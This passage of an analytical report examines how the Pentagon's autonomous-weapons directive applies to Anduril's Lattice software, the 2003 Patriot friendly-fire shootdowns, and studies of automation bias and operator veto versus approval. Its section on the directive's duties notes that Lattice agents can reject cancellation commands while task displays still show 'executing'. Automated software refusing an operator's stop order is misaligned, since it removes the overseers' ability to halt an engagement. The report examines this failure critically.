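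The narrower reading, which looks at each weapon and its controls, is practical because testers can put an interceptor on a range, and its limits on time, area and targets are specific enough to check. But if officials interpret "the weapon" too narrowly, an arrangement in which no human chose the target would fit no category. Suppose Lattice chooses a drone and sends an interceptor to destroy it, with no person involved. The interceptor alone doesn't select a target, so it isn't autonomous. It isn't semi-autonomous either, because that requires an operator to have selected the target, and the directive defines an operator as a person. The obvious solution is to count the software that gave the order as part of the weapon's controls, which would give Bondar and Mande most of what they want without a new definition.

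Their definition would matter more for a network with several effectors. Suppose Lattice connects a jammer that works automatically to an interceptor that waits for approval. On its own, the jammer is exempt because it is non-lethal and non-kinetic, and the interceptor is exempt because it is semi-autonomous. But if the network is judged as one system, it has an autonomous mode and can destroy things physically, so neither exemption covers it. It would then have to qualify as local defence or go to senior officials.

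A broad definition also makes it hard to say what the officials are approving, because the connected sensors and weapons differ between installations. If each new combination counted as a substantial change, the officials would have to keep reviewing the system, but otherwise approval for one site could cover combinations that nobody had tested. Bondar and Mande also write that the directive should cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which goes well beyond their own definition and could include a program that only correlates tracks.

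They don't want the review to cause delays. They urge the military to start experimenting with autonomy now, and call indefinite caution "not a neutral posture". They also complain that manufacturers' software, including Lattice, works only with the maker's own drones, but in Army and Northern Command exercises Lattice connected equipment from many companies. Correcting this mistake strengthens their main argument, because software that directs many companies' weapons is a better candidate for review than software that directs only Anduril's.

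Tan would keep the directive's structure and tighten its terms. For Lattice, the most useful change would be a clearer limit on what counts as a specific target group, which could settle the cases of the scattered tanks and the growing list. Tan also wants the Pentagon to clarify where AI systems that plan and propose actions fit. Tan is closer to the CSIS position than these proposals suggest, accepting that autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected platforms, which could make definitions focused on the weapon harder to apply.

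A workable rule would count software as part of the weapon system if it can order an attack without a person involved, and exclude software that only supplies information. For most Lattice installations, classification would then depend on which accounts can create a strike task, and officials could check that in an afternoon. The rule would still exclude the correlator, even though an interceptor can be sent at the wrong aircraft if the correlator merges data incorrectly, so the testing rules would have to cover that risk.

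### What is public about the directive's duties

The duties on interfaces, testing and control apply even to exempt weapons, and public evidence about Lattice covers parts of each.

Mako writes that Lattice presents complex sensor data on a single display so that operators can quickly understand and verify its recommendations. That describes the display's purpose but doesn't establish how often operators reject wrong recommendations. Anduril's *Operate on tasks* describes a service that lets an app follow the creation and progress of every task in an installation, which would help to meet the requirement to show a system's status. However, its sample monitoring code prints only each task's identifier and status, so an operator's screen built the same way would show "executing" both before and after an agent refused a cancellation. Anduril doesn't appear to have published the screen on which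 a crew approves a shot, or explained how that screen shows that automatic fire is on.

For testing, Mako describes simulations with the software alone and with real hardware connected, followed by flights that mix real and simulated elements. Trials at Edwards Air Force Base also confirmed procedures for operators to launch and recover the Fury and give it new tasks in flight. These tests are relevant to whether the aircraft follows human instructions. The directive also requires tests against an enemy who adapts. The military may have run such tests and classified the results. Mako warns that proprietary algorithms are difficult to validate fully under jamming and that legal reviewers may not see everything.

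Gallego (2026) includes the ability to terminate an engagement among the directive's central protections. Lattice's general interface doesn't guarantee this ability, because agents can reject cancellations. A supervised weapon can still meet the requirement through its own software or a separate stop command, so this isn't a breach. But connecting a weapon to Lattice doesn't make the weapon operator-supervised. Someone has to show that each weapon's stop command works in time. Mako describes a useful safeguard in Shield AI's Hivemind, where independent monitors keep the AI's behaviour within preset limits, but doesn't describe an equivalent in Lattice.

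There seems to be no public record of whether any weapon linked to Lattice has undergone a senior review. In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had been required to undergo one. Anduril had not yet unveiled Roadrunner, Bolt-M or its uncrewed fighter. In August 2023, a senior official told DefenseScoop that the department had started the process under the revised directive, but the details were classified. The Pentagon has released little information since.

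Based on their public descriptions, Anvil and Bolt-M probably didn't need the review, because an operator orders each attack. Roadrunner's status depends on what its other modes allow. The YFQ-44A's status depends on the "pilot-defined parameters" for its weapons. If a pilot can define them as an area and a type of aircraft, it belongs in the same category as the truck-hunting drones. The Pentagon could clear up much of this uncertainty by publishing each weapon's category, but an enemy would then know which weapons have to wait for a person's order.

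## The Patriot fratricides of 2003

The US Army has already used Patriot, its main air and missile defence system, in combat in a mode in which it fires unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In another incident, an American pilot fired at a Patriot radar. Trained soldiers were watching the screens during both shootdowns, so these cases are some of the best combat evidence of what human supervision can miss.

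### What the software did and what the crew did

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit at screens. Several batteries report to a battalion command post, where a tactical director oversees the air battle.

In 2003 Patriot's software classified each track by its flight path and other characteristics, including any failure to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. It showed the crew the result as a symbol, such as one for a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Army air defences, describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode the system fired only if an operator authorised it, while in automatic mode it fired unless an operator stopped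 it. Operators could also abort a missile in flight, but automatic mode gave them few other ways to influence an engagement.

The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews used it against Iraqi Scuds, because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to manage each step. In 2003 crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage a short-range Iraqi FROG-7 missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

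According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, Patriot's job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles and defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft. Both crews that shot down a friendly aircraft believed they were firing at a missile.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. (It was still 22 March in Britain, so some accounts give that date.) The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found.

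The pilot had just begun to descend towards the base. The descent matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the battery's screen displayed a symbol for one heading straight at the crew. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defence, and they launched a missile. It hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, instantly killing the pilot and navigator, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

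The crew knew little beyond what the screen showed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so soldiers could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of nearby friendly aircraft. Their equipment could send queries in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used.

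The Tornado's crew didn't know anything was wrong either. Ground staff had checked the Mode 4 transponder before the flight, and the navigator had checked the switches at the appropriate times. The board concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. If the failure disabled the whole transponder, loading the Mode 1 codes would have made no difference.

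Sources disagree about how long the Patriot crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, and adds that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals. The British figure is probably the better guide, because the British board was investigating this shot and had witness statements, while Hawley's figure appears in a passage about ballistic missiles. The crew could have waited for a while if they had a minute, but in ten seconds they could have done little except trust the symbol or reject it.

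US Central Command's investigation found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures and rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but injured nobody, according to Central Command's first statement, reported by Fox News. The Defense Science Board says the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing, but Central Command mentioned only the lock in its statement. No full official account seems to be public.

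Pilots had come to fear Patriot by then. In Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth describes aircrews who manoeuvred hard, dropped chaff and called radar planes to get a Patriot battery to break its lock. The F-16 pilot had no automatic firing mode but made a mistake similar to the Patriot crew's. Both had an alarming signal that could plausibly have come from an enemy, and both fired without waiting to find out more.

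### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, they left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so nothing could launch until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was near Karbala in central Iraq, flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* with another F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account of the first steps, and Hawley explains the role of the firing mode:

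1. A Patriot battery identified White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which designated the track a missile.
2. Seconds later, a second battery also detected a missile and decided that it was heading for that battery and the troops it was defending.
3. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".
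4. The tactical director ordered: "Bring your launchers to ready."
5. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready.

White saw two white flashes and tried to evade the missiles. His father told NBC News (*Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*) that, according to Navy officials, the missiles destroyed the aircraft in less than ten seconds. White was 30. The other F/A-18 returned to the carrier.

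The Washington Post wrote that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command, as quoted by NBC News, said that the command post ordered the battery "to launch status" and that this broke proper procedures. This wording better fits Hawley's account, in which the tactical director wanted only to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that a ready launcher would fire by itself. The precaution commanders had introduced after the Tornado therefore failed because its effect depended on another setting.

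*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes the screens in more detail, mostly from unnamed sources. Robert Riggs was a Dallas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion earlier in the war. The battery's screen showed a ballistic missile that several batteries were tracking, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery. The soldiers could have called up data showing whether the target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could check. The crew celebrated what they thought was a successful interception.

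On another battery's screen, about 100 miles to the south, the second F/A-18 changed from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say that officers there had more time, examined the flight data despite an order to launch, and held fire. If so, they caught the same kind of error that the other crew missed.

It isn't clear whether the fatal track was White's aircraft. Central Command says the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley wrote in 2017 that electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track, and that the Patriot missile's seeker then found the F/A-18 nearby. The difference matters for supervision because checking the track's speed would have exposed the mistake if the software had mislabeled a real aircraft, but might have reinforced it if the track was false and moved like a missile. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders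 was working, so the question may never be settled.

The consequences for the tactical director are also unclear. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missiles after launch, a criticism Hawley considered hindsight. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. If the missiles hit in under ten seconds, the director had very little time to realise that they had launched and that the target was friendly.

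### Two in eleven, or two in 41,000

American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two, or 18%, were the fratricides. That percentage does not measure the chance that a friendly aircraft near a Patriot battery would come under fire.

The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights during the war and about 60 Patriot fire units, including those of allies. Two losses in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,500. This figure is misleading too, because many flights never came near a battery, while others passed several. But a very rare error can still account for a large share of engagements, because there were over 4,000 friendly flights for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged. If Iraq had fired 900 such missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and still made the same two mistakes, fratricides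 would have been about 0.2% of its engagements, but the same three people would have died.

Eleven engagements are also too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If they had been independent trials, two errors in 11 would be consistent with a long-run rate of anywhere from about 2% to 52%. They weren't independent, because the first fratricide changed how crews used their launchers before the second. The count also leaves out the times when a friendly aircraft appeared as a missile and nobody fired, which would be more useful for judging the software.

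The nine successes also cover only some of the missiles Iraq fired. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, and Patriot engaged nine. Of the others, four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. There was no official explanation for why Patriot didn't engage the remaining nine, though the Army's report implied that at least three weren't heading for anything that needed defending. The Defense Science Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because none of the missiles threatening its assigned areas caused damage or deaths.

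### Classification rules, IFF and missing communications

The British board named eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, without ranking them. One was the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile. Patriot's developers had based the criteria on missiles from around the world, which made them so broad that an aircraft descending normally to an airfield could match. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria might miss an unexpected missile, but a battery surrounded by friendly aircraft has good reason to accept some of that risk.

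The crews may not have known how broad the criteria were. Douglas's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an Army information paper, describes general knowledge of Patriot's initial settings and their effect on the air battle as "minimal". There had also been warnings about misidentification. Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 exercise and made simulated attacks on friendly forces in another in April 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

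IFF problems help explain the loss of the Tornado, but the published accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown don't attribute it to IFF. The British board concluded that a Mode 4 IFF reply would have prevented the Tornado engagement. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 performed very poorly across the force, as it had in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

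Both inquiries also criticised poor communications. The Defense Science Board said people assume that air-defence systems routinely share and match their tracks, but the links and the ability to do so were "simply not there". The British board thought that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have been more likely to recognise it as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had a wider picture of the operation.

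The F/A-18 case complicates this explanation because the batteries and the command post were in contact, and that contact made the mistake more convincing. Two radars of the same type running the same software may make the same mistake, so their agreement was weak confirmation.

Warnings about faults also failed to reach some units. A battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but the Army didn't tell units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, according to an internal report quoted by Riggs. Someone could have sent those units a message, so they didn't necessarily need a better network to learn about the problem.

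The Tornado might have survived if any one of several things had been different, such as the Patriot's classification criteria, the aircraft's transponder, how long the Patriot crew waited before firing, or the aircraft's route. Planners had not allowed for the batteries' positions in the procedures for returning to base. The inquiries' explanations are therefore mostly compatible, and none has to account for the whole event.

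### Training and trust

Hawley's explanation concerns how the Army prepared people to supervise Patriot. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate. He worried about a lack of vigilance and an "absolute trust in automation". The laboratory's team read the inquiry reports, interviewed people and watched crews train.

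Hawley's 2007 report describes a culture that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Training consisted mostly of fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. In *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, Hawley and Mares (2007) quote the Army board's statement that Patriot was "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little training. The team concluded that the crews showed automation bias.

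It put much of the blame on decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without determining whether people could reasonably do it. Tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks, but this information didn't reach the training courses. Hawley had warned of such problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. That makes the explanation more credible than one devised after the event, but it also gave Hawley a reason to see the incidents as confirmation of the warning.

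The trust explanation fits the Tornado case well. The crew had time to wait, and they had been trained mainly to recognise generic threats rather than the threat from Iraq or false alarms.

Excessive trust in the system explains the F/A-18 case less well. Soldiers in that battalion had seen false missile tracks for weeks. Riggs watched an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into their operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" because the missile on the screen was actually a Navy jet. According to Riggs's sources, the track on 2 April looked different from the earlier false ones. The day after White's death, the same battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. Its crew had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but didn't, so these soldiers were clearly able to distrust the system. The main problems on 2 April were probably the apparent confirmation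 from other batteries, the lack of time, and an order that had a greater effect than the tactical director intended.

### Postol's ghost targets

The MIT physicist Theodore Postol proposed a possible technical reason for the false tracks in a set of slides titled *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. In this scenario, two similar Patriot radars illuminate the same aircraft. One radar receives the echo of its own pulse and, slightly later, an echo of the other radar's pulse. If it treats the later echo as its own, it registers a false second object farther away.

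A delay of 0.1 milliseconds, the figure in one of Postol's examples, would make the ghost appear 15 km beyond the aircraft. Radio waves travel 30 km in that time, and a radar halves the distance because its pulse has to go out and come back. The ghost also appears higher than the aircraft because it lies along the same upward line of sight. For an aircraft 30 km away at an altitude of 9 km, the ghost would be 45 km away at an altitude of about 13.5 km. Postol argued that for some aircraft altitudes and some distances between radars, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

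The Army wrote in its own history of the war that electronic interference could have contributed to the loss of the F/A-18, which gives Postol's theory some support. In a 2017 account, Hawley also attributed the false track to interference. Neither source confirms the particular mechanism Postol proposed, and he had to estimate where the batteries were. His slides also don't explain why two batteries seemed to detect the same missile. Each radar's ghost would lie along its own line of sight, and the two lines cross at the aircraft, so beyond it the ghosts should usually be in different places. Perhaps the software or the operators matched two ghosts that didn't belong together, but the slides don't establish this. The theory also doesn't explain how the Tornado was classified, because the British board traced that classification to the aircraft's actual descent.

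### What the Army changed and what Hawley still found wrong

Hawley reports that after White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, first removed all of the units' authority to engage, even in self-defence. They then needed specific permission for every shot, and there is often no time to request it when a ballistic missile is incoming. This practically took Patriot out of the war, but Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

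The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It requires operators to consent explicitly to an engagement, without making them put the launchers on standby. Making a launcher ready therefore no longer amounts to permission to fire, as it did for the tactical director. The chain of command also gained more oversight of firing decisions, and instructors began teaching crews how to question the software's classifications.

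British commanders concentrated on the aircraft, recommending an IFF check between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure on the Tornado. The Defense Science Board also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft.

A large software update, PDB-6, was supposed to correct many of Patriot's faults. Crews trained for its operational test in 2005 and 2006. Hawley reported in 2007 that fratricides, dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The crews had trained badly, so the results don't show how much of the problem lay in the software. But the Army's evaluators concluded that operating PDB-6 demanded more than the current training standard provided. Hawley complains that the request to release the software nevertheless mostly ignored the human problems.

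Hawley reported in 2011 that the Pentagon's director of operational testing had made the same point about training after a later test. By then units could buy more training equipment, but the Army had done little to change how it taught people to use Patriot. Soldiers also kept moving to other jobs before they became experts.

In 2017 Hawley still found training too short for such a complicated system. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when the tests departed from the script. Rules had long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but no one had clearly defined it, and officials would claim to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Hawley considers a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

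Hawley would keep automatic fire, which can be necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once. An operator who trusts the software too little can let attackers through. The Army has difficulty training operators to recognize when automatic fire is needed.

### What carries over to Lattice

Investigators had access to witnesses, wreckage and classified records for the Patriot cases, but no comparable evidence about Lattice in combat is public. The comparison can therefore identify risks but not show how often they occur.

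In both Patriot and Lattice, software can label a track before a person has examined it. Patriot crews saw a missile symbol but not how broad the rule that produced it was. A Lattice operator who sees a hostile icon may know just as little about its rule, and so have no reason to override the label.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and still chose wrongly. Many counter-drone crews may have less time, although they could have more if radar detects a slow drone early.

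The tactical director at least received separate reports from two batteries. Lattice may merge such reports before the operator sees them, which would make it harder to notice that both came from the same type of radar. Newer military networks also have trouble matching data. On the USS *Gettysburg* in 2024, IFF replies sometimes failed to match the tracks in the Navy's system for sharing radar data, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

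Lattice's tasks are more explicit than "Bring your launchers to ready", because a strike has its own task type, but a similar accident is still possible if an order's effect depends on a setting. For example, a program might have prepared strikes on five tracks and be waiting only for the weapons control status to change. An officer who then moves the battery from weapons hold to weapons tight, meaning only to let the crew start assessing targets, would launch all five. Weapon Safe suggests a remedy, a separate consent to fire that no other command can supply.

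### Where Lattice differs

Lattice can draw on cameras, radio receivers and several kinds of radar. A delayed radar pulse wouldn't affect a camera, and an infrared picture of a jet could show that it had been mislabeled as a missile. This helps only if the camera is pointing the right way, which it wasn't at Tower 22, and if a person or the software uses the picture in time.

The usual targets are small drones, which are much slower than ballistic missiles, and shooting down a friendly one normally kills no one. But many drones have no IFF transponder, and they share the sky with helicopters and airliners. A base with one hostile drone for every 4,000 friendly or harmless aircraft would face the same problem Patriot did in 2003, and would need an extremely low error rate to avoid shooting down the wrong aircraft.

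Cheaper interceptors could make a mistake more or less likely. A Patriot missile costs millions of dollars, which gives a crew some reason to hesitate. Firing a cheap interceptor at a doubtful track wastes little money and does serious harm only if the track is a crewed aircraft. But a reusable interceptor such as Roadrunner can give its operator the second look that commanders wanted after the loss of the Tornado.

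Software for Lattice can probably change much faster than Patriot's did. PDB-6 was still in testing three years after the shootdowns, while Hegseth wants network authorisation for tested counter-drone software to take only days or weeks. A developer could tighten a bad classification rule during a war, and every site could have the correction before the next attack. Retraining operators is harder. Hawley's team was mildly surprised by how much extra training even its improvements to operator control required, and a crew that gets new software every few weeks may never have time to learn how the current version fails.

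## What an operator supervising the software can catch

Hawley's team blamed the Patriot shootdowns partly on the crews' trust in their software, but those crews also had little time, poor communications and little to look at besides a symbol. In experiments, researchers can separate these causes by programming an aid to be wrong at chosen moments, leaving the correct information on the screen, and counting how often people notice.

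### Two errors of automation bias

Automation bias leads people to act on wrong output from the software (a commission error) or to miss something because the software didn't report it (an omission error). Suppose Lattice labels a rescue helicopter hostile while the camera picture beside the label clearly shows a helicopter. An operator who approves the shot anyway has made a commission error. If a drone crosses the camera picture but the software never creates a track, an operator who watches only for icons may make an omission error.

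In both cases the operator had enough information to get it right. Other failures can look the same in an accident report:

| Cause | What happens at the air base | How it differs from automation bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overload | Twelve tracks need a decision and the operator gets to five | The operator does better with fewer tracks and the same software |
| Lapse of attention | An operator who has been awake for 20 hours doesn't see a new track | It would happen without the software too |
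| Loss of skill | After a year of relying on labels, an operator can't tell a drone from a bird on camera | It continues when the software is off |
| Missing information | The software has merged two drones, and the display shows only one track | Even a very suspicious operator would probably miss it |

These causes often combine, since an overloaded operator has more reason to accept a label without checking it. Researchers can isolate automation bias by comparing how people handle the same events with and without the software.

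### Errors with the right answer on the screen

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment with a simulated flight task. *Automation*, Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half of them had an aid that announced the events and told them what to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

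Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. On average they underestimated the aid's reliability, thinking it was right about 82% of the time when its announcements and its instructions were each 94% reliable.

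The percentages shouldn't be applied to soldiers, because the participants were students with a few minutes of practice and nothing at stake. But like Lattice operators, they were busy, received mostly correct prompts, and had to look elsewhere on the screen to find out which ones were wrong.

Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, and Lauren Kahn used a task closer to target identification in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Their survey gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

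Survey respondents changed their answer 23% of the time. The recommendations were right or wrong at random, so this figure measures how much people relied on advice, not how often it misled them. People with a moderate knowledge of AI relied on it most, with an estimated 25% chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 20% for those who knew least and 16% for those who knew most. When the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, people switched more often for a human than for an AI. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary willingness to take advice.

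In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the survey respondents in 9.0%.

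These figures understate the error rate because only about half of the trials contained wrong advice. For those trials alone, the researchers estimated rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. These rates still include people who were already wrong before the AI agreed with them. If participants started out right as often as in the practice rounds (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), wrong advice overturned a correct answer roughly 11% of the time for cadets and 35% for the public.

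The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is hard to use because the trial count seems to include people who gave the right answer, got the same answer from the AI and kept it. The count is about what all the easier rounds with AI advice would produce.

The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Military training may explain it, but cadets also differ from the public in other ways, and they took the test three years later. The task is similar to checking a Lattice label against a camera picture, but the cadets had only one aircraft to look at, and the test didn't measure omission errors.

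Serving personnel did worse on a longer task. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), 36 active-duty personnel searched sonar images of the seabed for threats, a job they had trained for. Software marked possible targets, sometimes wrongly. Even when rested, the participants accepted 27% of the wrong marks and rejected 22% of the correct ones. They had over an hour to search, so lack of time doesn't explain the errors. But sonar images are hard to read, and they might have made many of the same mistakes without the software.

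### When there is little to check

People defer much more when they can't check the answer. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulated drone-strike experiments with 135 and 423 participants. In each round, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol. Participants answered from memory which symbol it had carried, got a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but participants didn't know its opinions were random.

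When the robot's answer differed from theirs, participants changed their answer in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Accuracy in these cases fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second.

Changing an answer may have been reasonable, because the participants were unsure, had no evidence left to examine, and had some reason to think that the robot was good at the task. Holbrook and colleagues write that the task bears no resemblance to real military threat detection. But the participants, like an operator whose display shows only a fused track, couldn't go back to the original evidence.

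People may defer because they don't notice the conflict at all. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), a virtual-reality study of drone teams, found that people who gave in to deceptive AI advice showed weaker electrical activity at the front of the brain as they pressed the button than people who resisted the advice. The paper interprets this as a failure to detect the conflict. That would explain why general warnings to be careful don't help much, but it is a big inference from a brain signal.

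People seem more willing to argue with a machine about ethics. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, found that participants often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none reported following it blindly. But people who defer may not realise or admit it. A recommendation to sacrifice one group for another is also more likely to provoke argument than a red icon.

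### Approving a shot or vetoing it

If the operator has only a veto, a wrong shot goes ahead whenever they do nothing. This probably lets more errors through than requiring their approval, and the few relevant experiments mostly support that.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) offers the most direct comparison of approval and veto. Each of its 41 participants supervised four simulated drones that photographed soldiers along several routes. In every five-minute mission, the drones missed two soldiers and, when they did the labelling, got two labels wrong. With approval, participants had to confirm or change each label before it took effect, while with a veto, labels took effect at once and participants could choose whether to review them.

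Participants got 89.1% of targets correct when labels needed their approval, 88.5% when they could veto them, and 84.3% when they did all the labelling. Under the veto, they left more wrong labels uncorrected and found fewer of the soldiers the drones had missed than under approval. Each mission had only two errors of each kind, so these differences depend on a small number of cases. The veto was easier than a real one because a participant could correct a label long after it took effect, whereas a Lattice operator may have to object before an interceptor arrives.

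In an earlier experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) tested four levels of automation with one person managing four armed drones. At the highest level, management by exception, the software acted unless the operator intervened. This level performed best on several measures, but the drones also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. A commander who looked only at those measures could easily choose it without noticing these mistakes.

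Higher automation can also slow people down when they have to take over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simulated air traffic control task, people with less automation were quicker to resolve conflicts that the software had missed. This is relevant when Lattice fails to track a drone, because the operator has to notice it and start the response without a prompt.

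### More alarms, less time and more machines

Requiring approval and allowing a veto fail differently when proposals arrive faster than an operator can check them. Suppose an operator needs six seconds to check a proposed shot properly, and 20 proposals arrive every minute, so ten go unchecked. Those ten targets survive if each shot needs approval, but the shots go ahead if the operator only has a veto. However, an operator under attack may well start approving proposals without checking them, and then approval gives friendly aircraft little more protection than a veto.

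False alarms make this worse. Smith and colleagues cite a simulated drone experiment in which people complied less with alerts when many were false. If an operator must approve each shot, ignoring alerts lets attackers through. If the operator can only veto shots, they might cancel good ones or stop reading the warnings that a shot is coming. Very reliable software can instead lead operators to trust it too much. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more of these automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

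The effect of time pressure is less clear. Horowitz and Kahn found that people were about three percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined time limits with more heavily obscured aircraft, so the result can't be attributed to the time limits alone.

The number of machines matters partly because operators lose track of what the machines are doing. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) modelled how many drones one person can handle. Including the time drones spend waiting for the operator reduced the predicted number by up to 67%, and most of that waiting came from operators losing track of the situation. Under management by exception, which removes much of the queue for approvals, the number still fell by 36%. If a model without waiting time predicted 12 drones, these reductions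 would leave about four and eight, respectively.

In an earlier experiment, Cummings and Mitchell found that operators' strategies held up fairly well across levels of automation when workload was low. A demonstration with one or two targets is therefore a poor guide to how the same operator would handle a swarm.

### A second person looking at the same track

Adding a second person may help little if both people see only the fused track. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that don't describe Lattice, that the software mislabels 20 of 1,000 tracks. If all 20 errors were independent of the display, such as labels that plainly don't match a camera picture, a reviewer who catches half of such errors would catch 10. If all 20 were built into the display, such as two aircraft merged into one track, the reviewer might catch only a tenth, or 2, because everything on the screen would fit the mistake.

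| Who checks | Errors left if all are independent | Errors left if all are built into the display |
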